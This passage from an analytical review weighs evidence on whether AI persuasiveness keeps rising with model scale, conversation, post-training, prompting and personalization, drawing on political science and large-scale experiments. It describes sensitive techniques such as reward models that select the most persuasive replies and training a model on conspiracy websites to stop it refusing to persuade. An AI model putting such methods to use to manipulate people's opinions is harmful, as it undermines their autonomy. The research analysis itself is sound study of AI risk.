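of its audience. An argument so good that everyone who understood it yielded would raise the figure only to $0.6^4 \approx 13\%$. Beyond that, a better argument could do nothing, because the remaining losses come from inattention, confusion, forgetting and inertia.

That limits what better arguments can achieve, but it barely applies to survey experiments, where researchers pay participants to read the message and ask for their opinion straight afterwards. Attention is therefore high, and participants have little time to forget. If effects level off in these experiments, the cause is more likely to be in yielding.

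John Zaller, a political scientist, developed a related account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, people must receive a message and then accept it, and political awareness has opposite effects on the two. Those who follow politics closely receive many messages but know enough to recognise and reject the ones that conflict with their values. Those who ignore politics would accept more but receive little. With invented probabilities:

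| Political awareness | Receives the message | Accepts it if received | Changes opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Middle | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Low | 10% | 70% | 7% |

People with moderate awareness change their minds most often. An experiment that makes everyone read the message changes this pattern, because the least aware people now receive it too. In this example, the share of them who change their minds could rise from 7% to as much as 70%. A message can therefore have a small effect outside the laboratory but a large one when people pay attention.

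Zaller also argued that people do not have fixed opinions on most issues. When surveyed, they put together an answer from whatever considerations come to mind. A message can change the answer by bringing one consideration to mind, and the effect fades when rival messages bring back others. Kalla and Broockman draw on this idea to explain why early campaign contact seems to work and then wears off.

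Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are vigilant and much less gullible than commentators assume. They compare a claim with what they already believe, consider whether its source is competent and honest, and judge the reasons offered for it. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile, so evolution should have favoured some caution. This caution explains why mass persuasion so often fails. Some persuaders can still do better than others, because vigilant people change their minds when a source they trust gives them good reasons. On this account, a model with better evidence and a better answer to each objection should be more persuasive, at least until it runs out of good reasons.

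Alexander Coppock, one of the researchers behind the 2016 advertising experiments, argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023) that persuasive information about a policy moves supporters and opponents slightly in the same direction, by similar amounts. If he is right, a small average effect does not hide a large shift among some people and a backlash among others, and a persuader would gain little by matching messages to groups. But parallel shifts can be any size. People who all move 3 points in response to one message might all move 10 in response to another.

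Groups can also respond differently to the same message. In North Carolina, the organisation that worked with Kalla and Broockman also handed out a leaflet attacking the Republican governor, who was running for re-election, over a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters seemed to respond positively and white voters negatively. The organisation then removed many white voters from its lists. A brief from the Scholars Strategy Network (2017) estimates that using experiments to guide targeting in this way added 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race. Kalla and Broockman are cautious about their few positive results close to election day, since some could be flukes. The estimates also rest partly on comparisons without random assignment.

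### From small differences to a ceiling

With this evidence, the argument that people are close to their limit runs as follows:

1. Skilled people have written many political messages and had good reasons to make them persuasive.
2. The effects of these messages differ by only a point or so.
3. A writer who always matched the best of them would therefore gain little.
4. No possible message would do much better than the best of them.
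5. So a more capable writer, including a larger language model, can gain little.

Campaign advertisements differ in effect by only a point or so, but the size of the difference depends on what the message is meant to change. In the archive that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, the standard deviation of the effects was on average about half the mean effect. The ratio was similar in Hackenburg and colleagues' single-message experiment on policies, at about 0.6 (3.4 points to 5.8), but the gap in points was several times wider than in the presidential race. The same best-of-a-hundred calculation gives an effect of about 14 points for policy messages. That figure is probably too high, because failed messages from weak models widen the spread, but even half the implied gain would be 4 points.

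This suggests that presidential advertisements differ little in how much they persuade mainly because presidential votes are hard to change. When people's minds are easier to change, the quality of the message seems to matter more.

The larger gap in the argument is the claim that no possible message would do much better, which the advertising experiments cannot support because they tested only existing messages. All 617 advertisements in the Swayable archive were videos for or against a candidate, and all came from one side of American politics. Campaigns that share consultants and read the same polls are likely to produce similar work. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that their data exclude advertisements that campaigns considered but did not produce. A narrow range of effects among similar messages is weak evidence about how well a very different message would work.

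Kalla and Broockman point out that, by applying psychological theories, scholars of voter turnout got sizeable effects from kinds of contact that had seemed weak. One well-known experiment used an ordinary letter telling people that their neighbours would learn whether they had voted. A researcher comparing earlier letters would have found small differences between them and might have concluded that mail could do no more. Kalla and Broockman consider similar advances in persuasion conceivable.

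It is also hard to predict which messages will work. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code the advertisements for features that scholars and campaigners consider important, such as tone, emotion, the type of speaker and the use of facts. Out of 39 comparisons across elections, only forcefulness had a significant effect in the same direction each time. More forceful advertisements did better in both 2020 groups, but only on how favourably viewers rated the candidate. Together, the researchers' main hypotheses explained at most about a third of the variation in effects, and in some elections none of it.

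This could support the case for a human limit, since there seems to be no recipe that a better writer could learn. But some advertisements did work better than others, and testing could identify them. The difficulty may be judging what will work on a particular audience at a particular moment. If larger models get better at this, they could capture some of the gain that campaigns now get from experiments. The archive contains no evidence on whether they will.

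Field experiments can find little effect for reasons other than weak persuasion. A letter has no effect if the voter throws it away unopened, and an advertisement has none if the viewer is looking at a phone. Kalla and Broockman's doorstep studies avoid this problem because a canvasser spoke to every person in the comparison. However, they do not distinguish a message that never persuaded anyone from one whose effect disappeared under weeks of news and rival advertising. In Ohio, canvassing moved opinion by almost 6 points before the effect wore off, so a survey on election day alone would have missed the change. Field experiments also usually measure the effect of one additional contact, but many contacts could add up even if each has an effect too small to detect.

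### A conversation with a larger and lasting effect

Broockman and Kalla came close to testing an unusual message directly in another experiment. *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016) studied doorstep conversations in Miami that aimed to reduce prejudice against transgender people. Existing theories held that such prejudices form in childhood and hardly change afterwards.

The canvassers asked voters for their views and showed them a video with arguments from both sides, but presenting arguments was not their main method. They then asked each voter to recall a time when others had judged them negatively for being different, and encouraged them to see a transgender person's experience in that light. At the end of the conversation, which lasted about ten minutes, they asked whether it had changed the voter's mind.

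The researchers had recruited 1,825 registered voters through a survey that did not mention the canvass. They randomly assigned households to get either this conversation or one about recycling. Canvassers reached 501 people, and the researchers surveyed them again after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months.

Those who had the conversation about prejudice rated transgender people about 10 points more warmly, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the other group did. For comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The difference persisted for three months. The conversations changed the attitudes of both registered Democrats and registered Republicans, and they worked whether or not the canvasser was transgender.

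The effect on policy support was smaller and took longer to appear. In the first two follow-up surveys, the groups did not differ in their support for a local law against discrimination. The researchers suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know what "transgender" meant, and added a definition to the question. In the next survey, the treatment group was 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3, or about 6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then showed everyone an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the gap between them remained, and at three months it was about 5 points on the 100-point scale.

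A six-point change on a policy question is close to what an ordinary 200-word message achieved in the later experiments with language models. The more striking results are how long the effect lasted and how far attitudes changed on a subject where researchers had expected firm resistance. But the sample was small, and the policy results only just reached statistical significance. Broockman and Kalla also did not compare the conversation with a conventional argument of the same length, so they could not be sure that taking another person's perspective caused the effect.

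The experiment is still evidence against a general ceiling of a point or two. It also shows that a limit estimated from methods already in common use can be too low. Most earlier brief interventions had failed or had only temporary effects, and someone who had seen only those would have predicted a much smaller result.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make what looks like a version of the saturation argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will transform society gradually, as electricity did. They doubt that it will far surpass people at most real-world tasks, because human performance in many areas is already near the limit of what is possible. Their two examples of such areas are forecasting and persuasion, while chess is an exception.

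They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, especially if those humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuasion, but only for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

This claim is about actions that require people to give something up. Someone who changes their mind about the electoral college in a survey gives up nothing, so the size of the effect on that opinion does not test the prediction. The same applies to the 2026 result in which AI moved policy opinions further than coached championship debaters did. A direct test would need to ask people for something they had good reason to refuse, such as their savings or a password, and compare how well AI and trained humans did at getting it.

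There is some reason to expect a lower limit when a persuader wants people to harm themselves. On Mercier's account, people can accept a good argument because it gives them reasons to change their minds, but such a persuader has few honest reasons to offer and must rely on deception or misplaced trust. Fraud sometimes succeeds this way, and how often depends on how well the deception is hidden. The experiments on campaign messages did not measure how much a more capable deceiver would gain.

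## Whether conversation restores the returns to scale

In a conversation, a model can answer objections and keep adding evidence for as long as the other person stays. A 200-word message gives a capable model little chance to use its knowledge, because the reader cannot object, ask for a source or point out which part failed to convince them. If the short format keeps larger models from showing their full persuasive ability, the persuasive effect should rise more steeply with scale in conversation than in single messages.

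### The conversation experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025 and published them in *Science* in December 2025. The experiments included 42,357 people, but the researchers report 76,977 participants because they count people once for each experiment they joined. Participants explained their view on one of 707 political issues in their own words, and most of them then talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, or continue for up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

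The first experiment was the main test of scale. It used ten issues on which public opinion was not already close to either extreme. The researchers gave ten freely downloadable models, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary chat conversations. They compared these with models post-trained by their developers, including GPT-4o. The later experiments added GPT-3.5, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and a newer version of GPT-4o.

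Scale here means training compute, not parameters. Compute figures for the commercial models are outside estimates, mostly by the research organisation Epoch AI. The figure for GPT-4.5 relies on industry insiders' remarks that it took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4.

Each conversation also used one of eight prompts, chosen at random. One told the model to supply facts and evidence, another to tell stories, and another to appeal to the listener's moral values. A model's measured effect is therefore an average across prompts, some of which suited it better than others.

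### Conversation against a single message

In two of the experiments, some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o moved opinion by 2.94 points more in conversation than with its message (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 4.43). For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (2.55 to 4.65). The researchers calculated that conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5.

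Each comparison used one model and randomly assigned people to the two formats. The people who read a message therefore had not reached the limit of their persuadability, which is above the six or seven points that a short message achieved.

The experiments did not include a written text as long as a conversation, so they cannot show whether conversation persuaded people more because the model replied to them or because they read more. The advantage was also short-lived. Among people in the first experiment who answered a second survey a month later, the effect of talking with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the effect of the message had fallen from 6.1 to 3.0.

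### An experiment in which conversation did not help

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversation. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another, with 1,819, on how schools should handle controversial topics. GPT-4 argued against the view that the participant already held. It did so in one of four ways:

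- a generic message
- a message tailored to the participant's background and politics
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
- a six-turn motivational interview, a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons to change instead of giving them arguments

The researchers expected the effects to increase in that order. Instead, most treatments moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither kind of conversation clearly beat the generic message. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect.

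Limited precision may explain part of the disagreement with the British experiments. Argyle and colleagues had about 310 people in each group and estimated that they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points. They should have detected a three-point advantage for conversation, but their messages had smaller effects than the British ones. If conversation had increased a three-point effect by 41% to 52%, as in Britain, the gain would have been only 1.2 to 1.6 points, which they could easily have missed.

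The conversations were also shorter. Argyle and colleagues say their treatments took a few minutes at most and warn that longer conversations might work differently. They also measured opinion broadly. On immigration, they averaged answers about border spending, the number of immigrants and visas sponsored by businesses, so an argument could change someone's mind about one of these without affecting the other two.

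The most informative difference between the two sets of experiments may be what the model told people. Argyle and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of thinking harder about a message, so they checked that the arguments were similar in every group. They had GPT-4o summarise in one sentence the main argument each participant received. The summaries from messages and conversations overlapped strongly, so participants seem to have received much the same argument in either format. In the British experiments, conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive.

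Conversation may therefore help mainly by letting the persuader say more, with little benefit from the exchange itself. The weak results of the motivational interview, which offered no new information, fit this explanation. Neither team tested it directly by varying the amount of information independently of the chance to reply. Because Argyle and colleagues used only GPT-4, their results cannot show whether conversation favours larger models.

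### How the effect grows with compute

Across all the models in the British experiments, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points to the persuasive effect (1.07 to 2.13). Among the models with identical post-training, it added 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25). The table compares the measured effect of each of these models in the first experiment with the line Hackenburg and colleagues fitted.

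| Model | Compute (10²¹ operations) | Measured effect (points) | Fitted line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 7 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 26 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 58 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 168 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 336 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 720 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 768 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1,296 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 6,300 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
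| Llama3-405B | 36,450 | 8.7 | 8.8 |

The line is straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so it already has diminishing returns. To find out whether the effect levels off faster than that, the researchers also fitted a flexible curve that could bend. They then compared how well the line and the curve predicted estimates left out of the fit. Their score was the expected log predictive density,

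$$\text{ELPD} = \sum_i \log p(E_i \mid \text{all the other estimates}),$$

where $E_i$ is the measured effect of one model in one experiment. The score is higher when the fit gives a higher probability to what the left-out model actually achieved.

| Models | Estimates | Better predictor | Lead in score | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22 | Line | 0.51 | 2.54 |
| Identical post-training | 12 | Curve | 2.48 | 1.33 |
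| Developers' own post-training | 10 | Line | 1.21 | 0.46 |

The curve never did significantly better than the line, so Hackenburg and colleagues kept the line in all three cases. They detected no levelling off beyond the diminishing returns already built into the line. However, the curve came close to doing significantly better in the group that isolates scale best, where its advantage was almost twice the standard error. With only 12 estimates, the test could easily miss a slight bend.

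The bend seems to come mainly from the smallest models. The three smallest all fall below the line, while the largest falls almost exactly on it. A simple line through the four models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters rises about 3.1 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 1.6 for a line through the seven models from 7 billion upwards. These slopes are rough, because they give every model equal weight and the dividing point was chosen after seeing the results. But they suggest that the effect keeps growing, though more slowly, once models are reasonably competent. The largest Llama model, with about 50 times the compute and the same post-training, beat the 8-billion-parameter one by 3.5 points in the first experiment and 2.2 in the second.

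### Why commercial models show a flatter line

Among models with their developers' own post-training, a tenfold increase in compute added only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The slope differed significantly from that of the uniformly trained models. Results from the third experiment show how poorly compute predicted persuasiveness in this group:

| Model | Estimated compute relative to GPT-4o | Persuasive effect (points) |
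|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 1 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.05 |

A limit on human persuadability would not explain a flat line among the most capable models, because a shared limit would have stopped them all at the same level. Their effects differed by up to three points, well outside the margins of error, and the newer GPT-4o persuaded people more than Grok-3 with perhaps a twelfth of the compute.

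Differences in post-training are a better explanation. Qwen1.5-72B had a persuasive effect of 6.3 points with the researchers' post-training and 8.7 with its developer's, although size and pre-training were the same. That difference is larger than the expected gain from a tenfold increase in compute. Commercial models can therefore show how persuasive current systems are, but they are poor evidence about the effect of scale.

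Using the trend line for all models, Hackenburg and colleagues predict that a model with ten times the compute of the leading ones would add 1.59 points to a starting effect of 10.6, and one with a hundred times the compute would add 3.19. The slope for commercial models alone would give gains of about 0.3 and 0.6 points. The higher forecasts assume that future models will follow the trend across the whole range, which depends heavily on small models that nobody would now choose for a campaign.

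### Comparing conversation with single messages

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that "conversation could enjoy greater returns to scale than static messages", but they do not test this by comparing slopes. At first sight, the returns look smaller for conversation, with a gain of 1.83 points per tenfold increase in model size, compared with 2.9 points in the single-message experiment.

The two figures use different units, however. The larger models in the conversation experiment had also usually seen more training text, so compute rose faster than size. The largest had 810 times as many parameters as the smallest but took about 5,060 times as much compute. Converted to a tenfold increase in parameters, the slope for conversation is roughly

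$$1.83 \times \frac{\log_{10} 5{,}060}{\log_{10} 810} \approx 1.83 \times \frac{3.70}{2.91} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}.$$

A line fitted directly to the ten models' effects and parameter counts, weighting each model equally, has a slope of about 2.8. Both figures are close to the 2.9 for single messages, which has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 4.3. The overall slopes therefore provide no evidence that scale matters more in conversation.

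They may not be the right slopes to compare, though. The single-message experiment included models with as few as 70 million parameters, and many of their messages were unreadable or argued for the wrong side. The large gain from such a model to a competent one has little to do with whether short texts hide the abilities of very capable models. The smallest model in the conversation experiment had 500 million parameters, so fewer of its models would have failed so completely.

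The case for greater returns to scale in conversation is stronger among competent models. In the single-message experiment, size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness once the researchers accounted for whether messages completed the task. In conversation, a tenfold increase in parameters was still associated with about 2 extra points among models of 7 billion parameters or more. If the same increase is associated with almost no gain in single messages, then larger models have a persuasive advantage that appears in conversation but not in short texts.

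That condition is uncertain, because the single-message experiment's estimates for most of its smaller models were too imprecise to rule out a slope of similar size. The two experiments also differed in countries, issues and post-training. Reliability could explain part of the gain in conversation too. Staying on topic and on the assigned side is harder for up to ten turns than for 200 words, so larger models may have an advantage without arguing any better.

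GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 allow a more direct comparison, because the researchers tested both models in both formats. The advantage of conversation was 0.66 points greater for GPT-4.5, which had about 5.5 times the estimated compute. This gives an extra slope of

$$\frac{3.60 - 2.94}{\log_{10} 5.5} \approx \frac{0.66}{0.74} \approx 0.9 \text{ points per tenfold increase}.$$

The margin of error is about ±2.5 points, so the true difference could be negative, zero, or large enough to matter a lot. The models also differed in post-training, and the two experiments used different sets of issues.

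A cleaner test would be feasible, using two models with identical post-training and a hundredfold difference in compute. If each tenfold increase in compute added one point more in conversation than in a message, the larger model's advantage would be two points greater in conversation. Answers in the British experiments had a standard deviation of about 16 points after adjustment for people's starting opinions. With that much variation, about 2,000 people in each of the four groups (each model in each format) would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 8,000 is about a tenth of the *Science* study's sample.

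### When opinions move during a conversation

Longer conversations can reveal more of a model's ability only if people are still open to persuasion in the later turns. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* by asking Americans to rate their agreement after every message from GPT-5. Many of the conversations were about general claims, such as that social media are making people stupid, and were fixed at four turns. GPT-5 argued against the side the participant leaned towards.

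The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort 84 people into two groups by how their ratings changed. If the published fractions are shares of the 0–100 scale, the average final shift was about 4 points in the first group (44 people) and about 44 points in the second (40 people). The second group's ratings shifted a long way early on, then moved partway back and settled.

If this pattern is general, much of the persuading happens in the first few messages, and a more capable model would have to show its advantage there. An average effect would also hide two very different responses. But Moore and colleagues had a small sample and used a single persuader in these conversations. The algorithm divides people into groups even when they vary smoothly, so the result does not establish that there are two types of people. It also does not show that the 44 people who barely moved had reached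 a limit, since a different argument might have persuaded some of them. Asking people for a rating after every message may also have made them more conscious of changing their minds.

The early movement in human listeners contrasts with Ψ-Bench, where the stronger persuaders kept gaining ground with simulated clients as the conversation went on. Moore and colleagues give a reason to trust the human pattern more. They asked GPT-5.4 to rate how human a listener's replies and changes of belief looked. Real participants scored 80 out of 100, while a language model simply told to play the listener scored about 65. The simulated listener also responded too readily to a deliberately naive persuader. The steady gains in Ψ-Bench could therefore come partly from how language models play the listener.

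### Models from 2025 and 2026

The newest models in the *Science* study date from early 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues later ran experiments with expert human persuaders from October 2025 to May 2026, using ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. AI's average effect was 13.9 points in the first two experiments and about 13 across all three. The best model in the earlier series had reached 11.8 without any training for persuasion.

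This looks like progress between generations, but much more than the models had changed:

| | *Science* study | Experiments with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One of eight, at random | Always to supply information |
| Issues | 707 | 10, which elite debaters helped choose |
| Typical conversation | 7 turns, 9 minutes (averages) | 6 turns, 14 minutes (medians) |
| Control group | No persuasive conversation | Chat with ChatGPT-4o on a neutral topic |

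The prompt alone could account for the difference. In the third of the earlier experiments, people whose model had the information prompt finished about 3 points closer to the model's position than the average across all eight prompts. Adding those 3 points to the effect of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o gives nearly 15 points, slightly more than the later models' combined effect. The adjustment is rough because the 3 points are an average over several models, but it leaves no clear sign that persuasiveness rose between the two series.

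It would be equally wrong to conclude that persuasiveness had stopped rising. The debaters had voted for issues they expected to argue well, and opinions on those ten may have been easier or harder to change than opinions on the earlier 707. AI's lead over the human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points depending on the issue, so the choice of issues can matter considerably. The 13.9 points are also an average across several models, so weaker models could have hidden an improvement in a strong new one. Chen and colleagues' results for other recent models cannot extend this series because they measured opinion differently.

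Comparisons within the later experiments avoid many of these problems, because the models received the same kind of prompt and argued about the same issues. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently the best performer. It is newer than Claude Opus 4.1 and ChatGPT-4o, so the ranking is consistent with continued improvement. But GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 are also recent and did not match it, so recency alone does not explain its lead. The developers have not published the sizes of these models, so even a precise ranking would not show how much of Claude Opus 4.6's advantage came from scale.

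## Gains from training and prompting at a fixed model size

Researchers can also test for a limit on human persuadability by keeping a model's size fixed and retraining it, changing its instructions or telling it more about the person it is trying to persuade. Any gain in persuasion would mean that people had not yet reached their limit. A failure to produce a gain is harder to interpret, because the change may have been poorly chosen.

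### Post-training

The simplest comparison is between the two versions of GPT-4o in the *Science* study. Averaged over all conditions, the March 2025 version moved opinion 3.50 points more than the August 2024 version (95% confidence interval 2.91 to 4.09), a larger gain than Hackenburg and colleagues' trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. They assumed that the two versions were the same size and differed only in post-training, but OpenAI has not published the size of either. Even if that assumption is wrong, the gain shows that people who talked to the older version could have moved further.

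The researchers also did their own persuasion training. Their more successful method used a reward model, a second model that scores candidate replies. They built it by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a conversation would change the person's opinion. In the new experiments, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

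Using a reward model to choose replies raised the persuasive effect of two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, by 2.32 points on average (1.89 to 2.75), from a starting level of 7.3. The smaller model rose from 5.9 points to 9.0, ahead of the larger one without a reward model (7.6) and roughly level with the August GPT-4o. The comparison favors the small model because a much larger model chose its replies. But the small model wrote every word participants read, so it could already produce more persuasive replies than the ones it usually gave.

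Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had more success with imitation. They asked 835 Americans to read texts on ten political questions. Some of the texts came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at three successive stages of training:

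| Training so far | Average opinion change (their scale) |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy websites, to stop the model refusing to persuade | 0.103 |
| Plus arguments from a persuasion dataset | 0.178 |
| Plus pairs of arguments, one more persuasive than the other | 0.185 |

Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments raised its persuasive effect by almost three quarters. This may have worked here because the model had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites, which left more room to improve its arguments than in Hackenburg and colleagues' Llama models, which had already been trained on ordinary conversations.

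The last stage added almost nothing. Readers may have reached their limit, but with about 175 people in each group, the margin of error on that step is around ±0.05, so the study could also have missed a real gain only somewhat smaller than the previous one. The pairs also came from the same dataset as the earlier arguments, so the model may have had little new to learn from them. Other results in the paper are puzzling. Texts by GPT-4 did no better than neutral texts, although GPT-4 has moved readers by several points in other experiments, and a supplementary analysis gives differences between the groups that conflict with the averages above. The study is therefore only weak evidence about either training stage.

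### Asking for facts and evidence

Prompting can make a model more persuasive without changing the model itself. In the *Science* study, a prompt that asked for facts and evidence raised the persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, a gain of 2.29 points (1.84 to 2.75) over a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

Most other strategies were less effective. Letting the model choose freely among the strategies added 1.37 points, and a debating style added 1.26. Storytelling made no difference, and neither did telling people that others agreed. Appeals to the listener's moral values reduced persuasion by 0.78 points. Deep canvassing, a patient listening method that had worked in door-to-door conversations in Miami, reduced it by 1.53. The researchers caution that people may respond differently to empathy from a machine, so this result doesn't show that the method fails for human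 canvassers.

If people were approaching a limit, the prompt for facts should have helped the best persuaders least. In the third experiment, it did the reverse:

| Model | Average of the seven other prompts (points) | Prompt for facts and evidence (points) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.5 | 10.4 | 1.9 |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 | 11.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 15.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 | 15.4 | 3.5 |

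GPT-4.5 gained 3.15 points more than the August GPT-4o (1.35 to 4.94). The March GPT-4o gained 1.71 points more, but this difference is less certain. The article calls both differences significant, while its supplement gives a P value of 0.056 for the second. Some of the pattern could also come from the comparison group, which includes the harmful prompts. The more closely a model follows instructions, the more bad ones would reduce its effect. Even so, effects above 15 points are hard to reconcile with an audience near its limit at 10 or 11.

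Prompting for information does not help every model. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a similar instruction made GPT-4.1 less persuasive. Chen and colleagues also rated the style of conversations with four companies' models. The prompt made all four hedge more, by similar amounts, but only OpenAI's model became much less warm and affirming. Its rapport rating fell from 3.25 to 2.69, while Google's barely changed. The loss of warmth may have cancelled the benefit of the facts, although the ratings alone cannot establish that.

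### Why the reward model did less for commercial models

The reward model added only 0.63 points (0.21 to 1.05) on models with their developers' own post-training, compared with 2.32 points on the Llama models. Without the reward model, the developer-trained models already had an average effect of 9.8 points, while the Llama models averaged 7.3. This looks like the pattern a limit on human persuadability would produce, in which each further point is harder to gain.

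A short calculation shows how low that limit would have to be. Suppose that people stop at $c$ points, and that the reward model always closes the same fraction $f$ of the distance to $c$. Then

$$2.32 = f\,(c - 7.3) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.63 = f\,(c - 9.8),$$

which gives $c \approx 10.7$. But the March GPT-4o averaged 11.8 points without a reward model, and over 15 when its prompt asked for facts. People plainly did not stop at 10.7.

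The results for individual models don't fit either. The second and third experiments both included GPT-4.5 and the August GPT-4o, so each appears twice.

| Model | Without reward model (points) | With reward model (points) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.93 | 8.97 | 3.04 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7.64 | 9.76 | 2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (second experiment) | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
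| GPT-4o, August 2024 (third experiment) | 8.62 | 8.89 | 0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 (third experiment) | 10.51 | 11.78 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4.5 (second experiment) | 11.44 | 11.50 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.76 | 12.74 | 0.98 |

The gain drops from about 2 points to nothing between starting levels of 7.6 and 8.4, then partly recovers among stronger persuaders. A limit on human persuadability would not produce a sudden drop followed by a recovery. Who did the post-training also changes at that point in the table. The margins of error on the commercial models' gains are about 1 to 2 points, so the recovery could be chance. Still, the table shows no sign that gains shrink as the commercial models become more persuasive.

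Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' candidate replies were too alike. As with picking the best of several advertisements, the gain depends on how much the candidates differ. If their persuasiveness follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and the reward model's scores correlate with it at $r$, then choosing the best-scoring of $k$ candidates improves a reply by

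$$r \times s \times z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is about 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20. Halving the variety halves the gain. Extra candidates hardly compensate, since going from 12 to 20, as the researchers did in the third experiment, raises the gain by only 15%. They also drew all the candidates from a single prompt. The reward model could pick the best of 20 stories, but it could not replace a story with statistics.

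The number of factual claims is consistent with this account. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models, but only 0.32 for the commercial models in the third experiment. This is not decisive, because a reward model trained on human reactions would also stop favouring extra claims if they no longer persuaded people. The prompt for facts is better evidence. It produced large gains in the same commercial models that the reward model barely improved, so people could still be persuaded further.

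The reward model may also have been poor at identifying the best replies from the most persuasive models, such as GPT-4.5. It was trained on conversations from the first experiment, where no model's average effect reached 9 points.

Results from simulated listeners suggest what a shared limit would look like. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes training two small models by trial and error, rewarding them only for changing the beliefs of a stubborn simulated listener. Both models reached an average belief shift of 0.86, the 4-billion-parameter model from 0.49 and the 8-billion-parameter model from 0.37. In the *Science* study, by contrast, the commercial models with a reward model finished at different levels, ranging from 8 to 13 points.

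### Personalization

Much public worry about AI persuasion concerns messages that exploit personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways to use such data. They put a participant's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt, trained models on conversations that included personal details, and gave those details to the reward model. The two training methods also used age, education, party and several other attributes. Personalization added 0.43 points on average (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and at most 1 point in any version.

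Tailoring did no better in an earlier test of single messages. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages for individual Americans while they took a survey. Some people received a message tailored to their own attributes, others one tailored to incorrect attributes, and others a general one.

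| Issue | Tailored correctly (points) | Tailored incorrectly (points) | General message (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

The difference between correctly tailored and general messages was not significant overall. Tailoring to more attributes didn't help either, as each one added a statistically insignificant 0.13 points. A limit on human persuadability cannot explain these results. On China, the general message moved people almost 5 points more than the tailored one, so readers of the tailored message could have been persuaded further.

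Hackenburg and Margetts propose other explanations. The best argument for a policy may be the same for nearly everyone, which fits Coppock's finding that different groups respond to political information in similar ways. Tailoring would then add little even if people could be persuaded further. GPT-4's messages may also reflect wrong assumptions about what particular groups believe, or rely on stereotypes that put readers off.

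A model in conversation may also need less personal data in advance, because people reveal a lot about themselves when they reply, and the data may only repeat what they are about to say. In Chen and colleagues' style ratings, all four models with a plain prompt scored higher for tailoring their messages than for hedging or building rapport.

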